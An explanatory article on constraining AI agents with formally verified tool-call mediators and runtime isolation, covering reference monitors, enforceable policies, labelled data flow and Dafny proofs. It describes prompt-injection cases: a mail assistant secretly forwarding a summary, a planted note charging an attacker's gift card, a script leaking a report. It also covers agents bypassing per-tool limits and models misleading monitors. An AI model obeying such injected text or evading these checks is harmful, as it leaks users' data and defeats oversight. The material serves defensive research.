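# Combining formal verification of AI agent actions with runtime isolation

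## Agents, tool calls and the two places where an action can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model coupled to software that carries out what the model proposes. A model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can search the web, read files, run code or send mail. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that a small error of control then becomes an error of action. Two older techniques from computer science can limit the damage. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers. For agents, that program is typically a small checker that refuses any action that violates a written policy. Runtime isolation uses the operating system or the hardware to limit what a running process can reach, whatever code it runs. The two techniques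 act at different points between the model's text and its consequences, and an agent that both calls tools and runs its own code can do harm that is visible at only one of them.

### From the model's text to an outside change

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), which presents a policy language for agents, uses a task small enough to follow in full detail. An agent may read a private report. It has to pick out the public fields, look up the address of one person, Alice, and send her the result once. Suppose the agent also writes Python and runs it on the report, for instance to add up a column before drafting the summary.

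When the summary is ready, the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool (`send_email`) and gives its arguments (a recipient and a body). No email has been sent yet. The agent framework, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, parses the text and passes the arguments to the code that implements the tool. That code runs in a process. A process cannot access the disk or the network directly, so it makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel to open a file, connect to a server or write bytes. The kernel carries out these requests, data leaves the machine, and a message appears in Alice's inbox. The message is an effect, meaning a change or disclosure outside the agent's own workspace.

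A Python tool call follows the same path, except that its argument is itself a program. The framework starts an interpreter, and the script then makes its own system calls without going back through the framework. A few lines of code can open the report, connect to a stranger's server and upload everything, but at the level of tool calls there is only one event, a request to run some code.

An action can be stopped at two places along this route. The first is the tool-call interface, between the parsed request and the tool. A mediator is a deterministic program that admits or refuses each call at this interface. The second is the process boundary, where system calls reach the kernel. The isolation layer consists of the mechanisms that limit a process at or below this boundary, and a sandbox is the environment they create for the agent's code. Coding agents on the market already offer both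 kinds of control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists examples including Copilot CLI's options for allowing and denying named tools and Codex's choice of sandbox modes.

Instructions to the model are not a third place where an action can be stopped. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which places all enforcement between the model's decision and the event, cites tests of a proxy for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. When limits were stated only in the prompt, the rate of unauthorized calls was 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the allowed tools in the prompt lowered it to between 4% and 37%. When the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the registry, the rate was zero. Removing the tools guarantees this result by construction, because a model cannot invoke a tool that the framework does not offer, whereas a prompt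 provides no such guarantee.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the position of the boundary determines which operations are visible there and which effects a check can block. At the tool-call interface, the recipient is a named field that a program can compare with Alice's address, and the framework can record where the body came from. At the process boundary, the same action is a connection to a mail server and a stream of bytes, quite possibly encrypted, so the public summary and the raw report look alike. The uploading script is easier to stop at the process boundary, where it appears as an attempt to connect to an unknown machine, than at the tool-call interface, where it appears as a string of Python whose behaviour is hard to predict. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that three command-line coding agents enforced limits per tool and not per process, so an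 agent could complete a refused action through a different tool.

Some designs try to work out the purpose of an agent's actions at the lower boundary, where system calls are checked. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts a tool's system calls before the kernel executes them. It refers calls outside a prepared profile to a second language model, which uses the task and the tool call to judge whether they are necessary and safe. This can block one malicious operation inside an otherwise harmless script. But the decision then depends on a model's judgement, and nobody has the kind of proof about that judgement that is available for a small deterministic program.

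### The model as an untrusted party

Designers of both controls should assume that the model may propose any action. The most familiar cause of harmful proposals is prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads as data contains instructions. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) describes a mail assistant with one tool to fetch messages and another to send them. The user asks for a summary of her inbox. One message claims that, for legal compliance, the assistant must send a summary to an outside address and must not mention doing so. The assistant complies, and the summary it gives the user leaves that message out. In the report task, a sentence in the report could have the same effect.

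Ordinary error is another cause. A mail server times out, the agent tries again, and Alice receives two copies. A model may also pursue aims that its operators did not give it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites experiments in which hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, and concludes that a guarantee should not depend on what the model has learned.

A control at either boundary does not need to distinguish between these causes. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues aim to block calls that violate the policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately. *Kairos* (2026) goes further and assumes a fully adversarial agent that may try to mislead the monitor about the purpose of an effect. This assumption is too pessimistic for a model that only makes mistakes, but it means the defender does not have to establish whether the model is malicious.

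The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself establish. In *Agenra*, it includes the function that selects the public fields and the directory that supplies Alice's address. If an attacker changes the directory, the monitor will correctly apply its rule to the wrong address. The trusted base also includes the separation between the agent and the monitor, which Agenra enforces through the identity of objects inside one Python process. *Agenra* states that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. It may be enough for an agent that only submits tool calls, but an agent that runs its own scripts in the same process needs protection enforced below the Python process.

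### The reference monitor

The problem of a hostile party who can write programs is much older than language models. In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel how to stop a malicious user from taking over the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor. It checks every reference by any program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user behind that program may do. The study attached three requirements to any implementation:

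- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

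Anderson applied these to a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. For input and output, however, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also already broken into the system, so it was not safe from tampering.

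According to the same study, a system that lets its users submit only fixed kinds of query could be reasonably secure even on the machines of 1972, provided that the query program checked every reference to the data, its builders were trustworthy, and users could not write programs of their own. For users who could, the panel wanted control over the execution of arbitrary programs. An agent limited to a few tools resembles the query system, while an agent with a Python interpreter is a user who can write programs.

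In an agent deployment, different components meet the three requirements. A small mediator can satisfy the last one, and formal verification is the most thorough form of the analysis it requires. But a proof about the mediator's code cannot force a Python process to send its traffic through the mediator or stop that process from overwriting the mediator's memory. The isolation layer has to do both. The condition that every effect passes through the mediator is called complete mediation; Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity and assume it in their proof. *Kairos* is designed around the same condition. It places the agent, its tools and every process they start inside one isolated unit, and lets effects out only through a small fixed set of channels (file, network and control), so the monitor can treat an effect the same way whether a tool call or a script caused it.

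### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every policy. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limit for mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. He represents a run of the program as a sequence of steps σ, finite or infinite, and a policy as a condition on the set of all runs that a system can produce. A monitor has access to one run only, and only to the part that has already taken place. Three conditions follow for any policy that it can enforce:

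1. The policy judges runs one at a time. There is a test P such that a set of runs satisfies the policy exactly when P(σ) holds for every run σ in the set.
2. No continuation repairs a violation. If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some *i*.

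Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens. Schneider specifies them with automata. His first example forbids sending a message after reading a file. The automaton has one state for "no file read yet" and another for "file read". The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor stops the program if it then tries to send a message. The report task needs a looser rule, because the agent must read before it can write to Alice. Two states are still enough to limit the agent to one message. The first send moves the automaton from "unsent" to "sent", which has no transition for another send.

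Some reasonable requirements are not safety properties. The requirement that Alice eventually gets her summary is not one, since any finite run without a message could still continue with one. A mediator that refuses every action satisfies the whole safety policy but is useless. Strict secrecy is not a safety property either, because whether the email reveals something about the private fields depends on what it would have contained had those fields been different, and no single run includes that information. Monitors meant to protect secrecy therefore enforce a stricter rule that implies it, such as requiring the body to come from an approved redaction function. As a result, they also refuse harmless text that the agent composed in some other way.

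The converse of this result is false, because monitors cannot enforce every safety property. For example, a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. The result also applies only to monitors with limited powers. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that a monitor which can suppress a program's actions and insert others on its behalf can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. A mediator usually refuses a call, returns an error and lets the agent continue. According to Schneider, notifying a program instead of halting it does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies, so we should expect a mediator that only admits or refuses calls to be limited roughly to safety properties.

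Two of his other remarks apply directly to agents. Monitors that work in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies, so it makes sense to put one at each boundary. The automaton for "no send after read" enforces the intended policy only if its definition of a send covers every way of sending a message, including ways buried deep in the program. An agent with Python can also send messages over a network connection, so the limit of one email applies only to calls to `send_email` unless something else blocks network access.

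### Three meanings of verification

People use the phrase "verifying an agent's actions" for three different activities, and they give different assurances.

At run time, the mediator checks each proposed tool call against a formal policy, a set of rules written in a language with a mathematically defined meaning, and allows or refuses the call. Each decision applies only to that call in the current state. A bug in the mediator can produce a wrong decision that looks the same as a correct one.

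The checker is proved correct once, before deployment, for every call the mediator could receive. Moon and Varshney do this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the declared type, and prove that the surrounding framework follows the policy whichever action is returned. The proof therefore holds however capable or deceptive the model is, as long as its actions arrive through the typed interface. They recommend a sandbox for what happens beneath that interface.

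Plan verification checks the agent's whole plan before the first step runs. Meijer describes it as "generate, verify, then execute". The model writes a workflow in a restricted format, such as fetching emails, summarising them and returning the summary, and uses names for values that do not exist yet. Because the plan is complete before the agent opens any message, an instruction inside a message cannot add a step. An instruction hidden in a tool's description could still add one, so a static analyser searches the plan for forbidden paths, such as one from fetched mail to the body of a message with an external recipient. If it finds one, the plan does not run. The idea has a precedent in proof-carrying code from the 1990s, in which a program comes with a proof of its safety and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

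Like any other verification method, this one depends on the specification. Meijer imagines a user who asks for two text files to be deleted and a model that plans to delete all text files because that workflow is shorter. The plan passes if the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, but fails if it also requires all other files to stay unchanged. A difference between what a formal policy requires and what its owner wanted is called a specification gap, and proving that a plan satisfies the policy does not close it.

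Where it applies, plan verification has an advantage over a monitor, which may interrupt a task halfway and leave partial changes behind. Meijer now asks agents to submit machine-checkable proofs with their plans (*I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, 2026) and proposes automatic solvers that compare plans with formalised business rules (*Return of the Theorem*, 2026). But the method needs a complete, analysable plan before execution. The report agent may decide what Python to write only after it has seen the data, and an analyser can check little in a plan with the step "run whatever code seems useful". Meijer keeps run-time monitoring for what static analysis cannot settle, and he concedes that nobody has formally measured how planning in advance affects an agent's usefulness. The account that follows relies on run-time checking and proof of the checker, which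 do not require the agent to know its next step in advance.

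## How a mediator decides on one proposed action

A tool call rarely contains enough information for a mediator to judge it. For example, whether the agent may send an email depends on who owns the recipient address, where the body came from and whether an earlier attempt already sent it. The mediator has to get these facts from somewhere the agent cannot write to.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a mediator of this kind in *LEANGUARD* and measure what it stops and how much overhead it adds. They wrote LeanGuard in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so they can prove theorems about the same code that makes the decisions. Agenra, whose core is also compiled Lean, has finer rules about the data inside a call. This section therefore uses LeanGuard to explain the procedure and Agenra to explain the rules for the report task.

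### One call from proposal to outcome

Suppose the agent has redacted the report and looked up Alice's address, and the model now writes a call to `send_email`. Under LeanGuard the call goes through six steps:

1. The model proposes the call in the usual format. The host program intercepts it and treats it as untrusted data. The agent never writes policy rules, proofs or approval records.
2. An adapter, written for the particular application, takes a snapshot of the trusted state. It reads the application's own database, validates the arguments and derives the facts that the policy needs. The snapshot includes a digest of the state on which the decision depends.
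3. LeanGuard evaluates the policy on the call, the snapshot and the history of earlier events, and either admits or denies the call.
4. If it admits the call, it first writes a reservation into the history.
5. The tool runs and the message leaves the machine.
6. LeanGuard records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown.

The fourth step matters when the mail server times out. If LeanGuard recorded a send only after the server confirmed it, a message that arrived without a confirmation would go unrecorded, and LeanGuard would allow the agent's second attempt. Because LeanGuard reserves the operation first, the agent uses up a single-use operation at the moment of dispatch. An operation with an unknown outcome keeps its reservation and whatever quota it used. If the first message never left, the agent may not try again until somebody grants a new attempt. That is a nuisance for an email,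 but for a payment it is clearly better than risking a duplicate.

When a call also needs the user's confirmation, the host program builds a proposal from the exact action, its arguments, the digest of the state and the details shown to the user. A confirmation is valid only if it matches all of these, and it can be used only once. If the user approves one summary for Alice, the agent cannot use that approval to send different text or a second message.

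### What counts as evidence

Sankar and colleagues illustrate the danger with a customer who asks a shop for an exchange. A note planted in a tool's output claims that the customer has already agreed to the price difference and names a gift card to charge, which belongs to the attacker. An unguarded agent follows the note. LeanGuard denies the call because the history contains no confirmation and the customer's account contains no such card.

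LeanGuard accepts facts only from the database snapshot and its own record of earlier events. It never treats text in a tool's output as evidence, however official the text looks, because otherwise anyone who can put text in front of the agent could fake the facts that the policy requires. The mediator also does not have to judge whether a passage is truthful, which would require another language model.

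Alice's address, however, does come from a tool. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues have the application name one field of one directory lookup as authoritative before the task starts. The policy contains an empty slot for the recipient, which only a successful call to that lookup, with fixed arguments, can fill. Text in a document presented as a directory response cannot fill it. If a later lookup returns a different address, Agenra invalidates the slot for the rest of the task. An attacker who corrupts the later result can therefore prevent the delivery but cannot redirect it.

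Consent is the weakest kind of evidence because people give it in conversation, which then has to be converted into a record. In the LeanGuard experiments, a separate model call stood in for a trusted confirmation screen and made mistakes. For example, it left the user's payment limit out of an approval record, and LeanGuard's decision was correct only given that inaccurate record.

### The admission rule

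A LeanGuard policy contains three kinds of rules. A permit places an action in an authorized class, for example "the assistant may use `send_email` in this task". A requirement adds a condition, such as "the recipient is the address in the directory". A prohibition, which LeanGuard calls a forbid, blocks an action outright. If *c* stands for everything the decision may use (the call, the facts from the snapshot and the history), and the *p*, *r* and *f* are the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to it, then

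allow(*c*) ⇔ (*p*₁(*c*) ∨ … ∨ *p*ₖ(*c*)) ∧ (*r*₁(*c*) ∧ … ∧ *r*ₘ(*c*)) ∧ (¬*f*₁(*c*) ∧ … ∧ ¬*f*ₙ(*c*)) ∧ ErrorFree(*c*).

The mediator allows an action only when at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and no part of the evaluation failed. An action that the policy's author forgot about stays blocked because it has no permit. A broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement. A prohibition is logically equivalent to a requirement that its condition be false, and the policies that Sankar and colleagues wrote for one of their two benchmarks contain no prohibitions.

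Under the last condition, LeanGuard treats "false" and "could not evaluate" as different results and denies the call if any relevant part of the policy could not be evaluated. For example, a policy might prohibit sending to any address on a list of blocked recipients. If the list failed to load, an evaluator that treated the failed lookup as "false" would conclude that the address is not blocked and allow the call.

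### Rules about the past

Many policies depend on what has already happened. LeanGuard expresses them with three operators that look backwards over the history. Let the events be *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, with *e*ₙ the newest:

- "Previous *p*" is true if an event *e*ₙ₋₁ exists and *p* holds there. A rule for the report task could require that the last thing to happen to the report before the send was a successful redaction.
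- "Once *p*" is true if *p* holds at some event in the history. With it, a rule can require that the agent has looked up Alice in the directory. Its negation gives a limit of one: the agent may send only if it has not once dispatched a send.
- "*p* since *q*" is true if *q* holds at some event *e*ⱼ and *p* holds at every later event up to *e*ₙ. This can express that nobody has changed the report since the agent read it.

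The negated "once" is Schneider's kind of two-state automaton for a single message, written as a formula.

An author can restrict each operator to a window of time and to a scope. One LeanGuard policy requires the user to have confirmed a sensitive action within the last ten minutes. A scope limits the history to events that share a user, a conversation or a resource. Without a scope, "previous" would mean the last event anywhere in the system, so an unrelated calendar lookup between redaction and sending would make the first rule above fail.

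Agents often break rules of this sort. Of 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped in simulated customer service, 411 were mistimed. In most of these, the agent had acted before establishing the customer's identity or reading the record it was trying to change.

### Which emails the report policy refuses

For the report task, the history of calls is less important than the history of the data. Agenra attaches a label ℓ = (*s*, *C*, *t*) to every value. The sensitivity *s* is one of five levels from Public to TopSecret. *C* is a set of categories, such as "credentials", and *t* records whether the value comes from a source that the application declared trusted. When an operation uses two values, the result receives their join:

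(*s*₁, *C*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *C*₂, *t*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂)

When the agent combines two inputs, the result is as sensitive as the more sensitive input, has all the categories of both, and is trusted only if both inputs are. If the agent merges the public summary with a page of the raw report, the merged text is Confidential because the report is.

Agenra lowers a label only where the application allows it. The report policy allows this in one function, Sanitize, which selects the approved fields. Agenra marks the output of Sanitize Public, while the original report stays Confidential. Changing a label does not remove anything from the text, so Sanitize has to be part of the trusted base. Suppose the application also declares a Python tool whose output inherits the labels of its inputs. If the agent uses this tool to compute a column total from the report, the total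 is Confidential even if it is harmless, and the agent cannot mail it unless the application supplies another trusted function to release it.

A flow rule allows only Public data to reach the mail server. To prevent the agent from describing its data falsely, Agenra has it refer to a stored value by a handle, an opaque reference, instead of pasting the body into the call. The monitor fetches the value and its label itself, so the agent cannot attach the private report while claiming to attach the summary.

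Data can be Public and still be the wrong data to send. An outside document is also Public, and an instruction hidden in it could cause the agent to send its contents to Alice as though they were the summary. Agenra therefore has origin rules, which restrict which operation may produce a particular argument. In the report policy, the body of a send must be the output of a successful Sanitize call, and identical text from another source does not qualify. A policy author may list operations that preserve an origin, such as copying, but merging different values loses it.

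The last rules concern authority. The user's permissions and the application's own limits are kept in two lists, and both must permit the send. Each allows one message to the address in the recipient slot. Agenra counts effects rather than calls, so a single call that lists Alice twice needs two units and fails. It deducts from both lists or from neither, and deducts nothing for a refused call. If it admits a call, it deducts the unit before the mail tool starts and does not restore it if the tool fails.

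The monitor checks permissions and quotas first, then the flow rules, then origins, then any rules about approval and history. The table shows the monitor's decisions on emails that an agent might try to send because of an attack or its own error. The last two rows apply if the application also requires the user to approve each exact call.

| Proposed email | Decision | Rule that decides |
|---|---|---|
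| Public summary to Alice's address from the directory | Allow | All conditions hold |
| Public summary to any other address | Refuse | Permission: the address does not match the slot |
| Second message, including a retry after a failure | Refuse | Quota: the first attempt used it |
| Raw report to Alice | Refuse | Flow: the body is Confidential |
| Summary merged with part of the raw report | Refuse | Flow: the join is Confidential |
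| Public text from another source to Alice | Refuse | Origin: Sanitize did not produce the body |
| Summary edited after the user approved it | Refuse | Approval: it covers one exact value |
| Identical summary, computed again after approval | Refuse | Approval: the new value has a new identity |

The second-to-last refusal is right. The last one is stricter than most users would want, because such a monitor applies its rules literally.

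Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues point out that the policy still has a gap, because the origin rule checks only the immediate producer of the email body. If the agent runs Sanitize on an attacker's text, the output is Public and has the required origin, so the email passes. A second origin rule, which requires the input of Sanitize to come from the report, closes this gap and still allows all six legitimate orders of the task. An earlier version of the policy lacked even the first origin rule, and when the team replayed calls captured from attacked agents, that version allowed five that the rule rejects. In both cases the monitor enforced its policy correctly, and the fault was a specification gap.

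The same team attacked live agents with four fixed tactics. Without a guard, an agent built on a Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacked runs. It sent the report in none of the runs with Agenra, or with a simpler guard that the team wrote by hand. But with or without a guard, the agent completed its task of getting the summary to Alice in only 5 of the 20 attacked runs, compared with 5 of 5 runs without an attack.

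### What LeanGuard stopped and what it cost

The most detailed measurements of a mediator's benefits and drawbacks come from LeanGuard. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service in retail, air travel and telecommunications. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a policy written in English. The researchers turned the parts of this policy that a tool-call check can enforce into 45 rules, which a language model drafted and they corrected by hand. Each model then attempted 278 tasks without a guard, with LeanGuard, and with LeanGuard plus feedback after each denial.

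The unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found these calls by replaying the runs, which cannot show whether the customer had consented. With LeanGuard, the agents executed none. This follows from the design, since LeanGuard only dispatches calls that its policy allows and the count uses the same policy. The result confirms that the implementation works, but it is not evidence that the 45 rules are correct.

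The better measure for that is the judgment of a language model that compared the runs with the English policy. It flagged 9.7% of the unguarded runs and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and feedback, which is an improvement but much smaller than a fall to zero. Some of the remaining flags were errors by the judge, which had no access to the trusted facts. Others concerned requirements that nobody had formalized, such as when to transfer a customer to a human.

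Task success was 72.7% without a guard and 70.9% with LeanGuard and feedback, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.21). Success fell by 7.9 percentage points in retail and rose by about 2.5 points in each of the other two domains. When LeanGuard returned only a notice that the call had not run, overall success fell to 68.9%, a drop that chance is unlikely to explain (*p* = 0.007).

The feedback on a denied call lists the rules that failed and gives a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation. This feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, since agents less often repeated a call that had just failed. Agents later carried out 48 denied actions properly, up from 34 without feedback. Sankar and colleagues also built a search that changes the arguments of a denied call and proves that the policy allows the new version. It repaired 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument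 values, typically by changing the destination of a refund to the original payment method. So far they have run the search only on recorded denials, so its effect on live agents is unknown.

#### Prompt injection under a read-only policy

The second benchmark, DTap, measures prompt injection. In a direct attack the malicious instruction reaches the agent as a request, and in an indirect one it sits in data that the agent reads. LeanGuard's policies for DTap describe the effects of 199 tools, and every effect needs an explicit grant. The researchers granted the agents permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything.

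| DTap, all five models | Unguarded | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeed | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeed | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The last row changes how to read the other two. This policy blocks every booking, whether it comes from an attacker or a customer. In travel, finance and legal work, the success of direct attacks fell to zero, and so did the completion of legitimate tasks. These figures provide little evidence about whether a mediator can separate a malicious write from a legitimate one, because the policy forbids both. Sankar and colleagues describe the zero attack success rate as an upper bound on protection.

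Agents failed 1,918 legitimate tasks with LeanGuard that they had solved without a guard. Of these, 992 failed because of a single fault in the medical domain, where LeanGuard blocked agents from registering patients. Another 810 failed because they needed a write that nobody had issued authority for. Excluding the medical domain, completion still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

The result was most favourable in telecommunications, where adding a guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% and left task completion almost unchanged (75.1% without the guard, 75.3% with it). Legitimate tasks in that domain rarely need to change anything, so a read-only policy fits them. DTap does not include the case closest to the report task, in which the agent has permission for one consequential action and an attacker tries to misuse it.

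#### Tools without a predictable effect

LeanGuard can check a grant only if it can determine what a call would do. In attack runs outside the medical domain, 13% of the calls it stopped (3,187 of 24,461) used tools whose effect it could not determine. Examples are shell tools, whose effect depends on the command, and market orders without a price, whose cost is unknown in advance. LeanGuard refuses all such calls. This is safe, but it limits the method, because a mediator that stops every shell command is no use to a coding agent. The same problem applies to the Python interpreter in the report task.

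#### Attacks through the reply

Some attacks need no forbidden call. In DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of these runs, and no call at all in 158 of them. The harm was in the text of the agent's answer: a wrong bill amount, an invented company policy, a manipulated diagnosis, or a request for card details under a pretext. Among customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark judges on the answer alone, 30.2% succeeded with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. Under direct attack, five kinds of medical attack still had success rates between 21.4% and 37.0%.

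Agenra requires protected responses to pass through a declared exit, as emails do, so the mediator can refuse to show a Confidential value to someone who may not see it. But rules about labels, origins and quotas don't cover false statements, such as the report agent telling its user that the column adds up to 400 when it adds up to 4,000.

### What CaMeL, Progent and FORGE prove and enforce

Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard's decision procedure agrees with a separate mathematical definition of its policy language. Three other well-known mediators also decide on tool calls deterministically, but they have different kinds of guarantees.

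CaMeL divides the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes one model that sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, and another that extracts values from untrusted text and cannot give instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy at every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark. This protection depends on the interpreter's enforcement, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python, such as dynamic typing and exceptions, make plans hard to analyse and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues implemented the report task on CaMeL's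 policy engine and found that CaMeL's policies can express it, but they had to program the recipient check, the quota and the approvals by hand, whereas Agenra has declarations for them.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool names and arguments against a list of rules that a language model writes for each task and revises as the task proceeds. Its theorem concerns the revisions. If A(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, an automatic solver tests whether A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*) for each proposed new policy *P′*, and any revision that fails the test needs explicit approval. An injected instruction therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions without that approval. The theorem does not establish that the first policy was sensible or that an approval was wise. In the main experiment, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, but the researchers had set the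 system to approve every widening automatically. The reduction therefore reflects the quality of the rules that the model wrote, not the proved property.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records messages, calls and results in a graph of what may have influenced what. Its policies are written in Datalog, a logical query language that always terminates with a definite answer. One rule blocks any external message that depends, directly or indirectly, on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Palumbo and colleagues argue from the design, without a machine-checked proof of the code, that FORGE enforces its policy by construction, provided it intercepts every relevant action and its graph is faithful. FORGE has no built-in temporal operators like LeanGuard's, so an hourly limit requires bookkeeping with timestamps.

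FORGE provides the clearest evidence on why mediation reduces task completion, because it tested two policies on the same mediator. On AgentDojo, an agent with only a repeated reminder of the user's request completed 83.7% of legitimate tasks. Completion fell to 33.2% under the first policy, which refuses consequential calls once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. It was 62.5% under the second, which checks whether the user requested the particular effect and where its target came from. The 29-point difference between the policies came entirely from the second policy's more precise rules. Fewer than 1% of attacks achieved their effect under either policy.

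On τ²-bench, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks. The gain was concentrated in tasks where it had blocked at least one call, which suggests that a well-explained refusal can correct an agent as well as restrain it. LeanGuard lowered success on the same retail tasks, but Palumbo and colleagues used large commercial models and wrote their own rules, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models or the rules made the difference.

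## What is proved about the mediator and what the proof assumes

LeanGuard let no forbidden call through in its customer-service tests, but those tests contain only the calls that five models made. A deployed mediator may face a stronger model, or an attacker who has studied its code. A proof can rule out wrong decisions in advance only if it covers every call a model could propose. Moon and Varshney give such a proof for a small agent framework, and as far as they know, it is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

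### A model that may return anything

Moon and Varshney's proof represents the model as a procedure without a body. Dafny can infer only that the procedure's result has type `Action`. Verification researchers call this havoc semantics.

In the proof, a model's strategy can be any function from the history so far to a next action of type `Action`. If the model chooses at random, the proof applies to each possible outcome of its choices. If `Action` has no value that means "delete a file", the model cannot request a deletion from the framework, however it words its output.

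### A mediator with two actions

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a labelled transition system (*S*, *A*, *E*, *s*⁰, →). *S* is the set of states, *A* the set of actions the model may return, *E* the set of events at the boundary with the outside world, and *s*⁰ the initial state. The arrow represents the possible steps, in which action *a* in state *s* produces event *e* and leads to state *s′*. Every action must have at least one step in every state, so the mediator must respond to every proposal. A refusal is also a step, and its event has no outside effect.

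A toy version of the report task has two actions. Read fetches the report, and Send(*x*) mails the summary to address *x*. The state is either "unsent" or "sent", and it starts as "unsent".

| State | Action | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Read | read | Unchanged |
| Unsent | Send(Alice) | mail(Alice) | Sent |
| Sent | Send(Alice) | none | Sent |
| Either | Send(*x*), where *x* is not Alice | none | Unchanged |

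The policy is a predicate Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), which is true or false of a single step. For the toy mediator, Π is true when both of these conditions hold:

- If *e* = mail(*x*), then *x* = Alice, *s* = unsent and *s′* = sent.
- If *s* = sent, then *s′* = sent.

Π applies to one step at a time, but it limits the whole run to one email. The first email changes the state to "sent". The second condition keeps it there, so the first condition rules out another email. Schneider's two-state automaton imposes the same limit.

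Each row of the table satisfies Π, and the rows cover every action in every state. So every step of every run satisfies Π, whichever actions the model returns. The paper calls this property abstract havoc safety, and it is the first assumption of the soundness theorem. Dafny proves it for a real framework by checking the initial state and then an arbitrary step.

### From the simple system to the real one

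Real code is more complicated than one table. Suppose the programmer stores a log of the addresses that the mediator has sent messages to. The mediator sends a message only if the recipient is Alice and the log is empty, and it adds her address to the log before sending. The policy for this concrete system, Π_I, is the same as before, with "the log is empty" in place of "unsent". The table is now the abstract system, with policy Π_M.

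To transfer the result from the abstract system to the concrete one, the proof uses a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events. In the toy, R pairs "unsent" with an empty log and "sent" with a non-empty one, while Q pairs each event with itself. The concrete system refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

1. **Initial states.** R pairs the two initial states. In the toy these are "unsent" and the empty log.
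2. **Step simulation.** Take any two states that R pairs, and any step of the concrete system from there. The abstract system must have a step with the same action that produces a matching event (under Q) and ends in a matching state (under R).
3. **Safety preservation.** For any two steps matched in this way, if the abstract step satisfies Π_M, then the concrete step satisfies Π_I.

The second condition takes the most work to prove, because the verifier has to check every branch of the code. If the log is empty and the model returns Send(Alice), the concrete system mails Alice and adds one entry to the log. The abstract system can match this step by moving from "unsent" to "sent". If the model returns another address, both systems reject the request and neither state changes.

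The proof fails if the programmer adds Alice to the log only after the mail server confirms delivery. If the server sends the message but times out before confirming, the concrete system has produced mail(Alice) and its log is still empty. The abstract system can match that event only by moving to "sent", which R does not pair with an empty log. This violates the second condition, so Dafny rejects the proof and the programmer learns of the fault before anyone uses the mediator. LeanGuard avoids the same duplicate-email fault by reserving an operation before dispatch.

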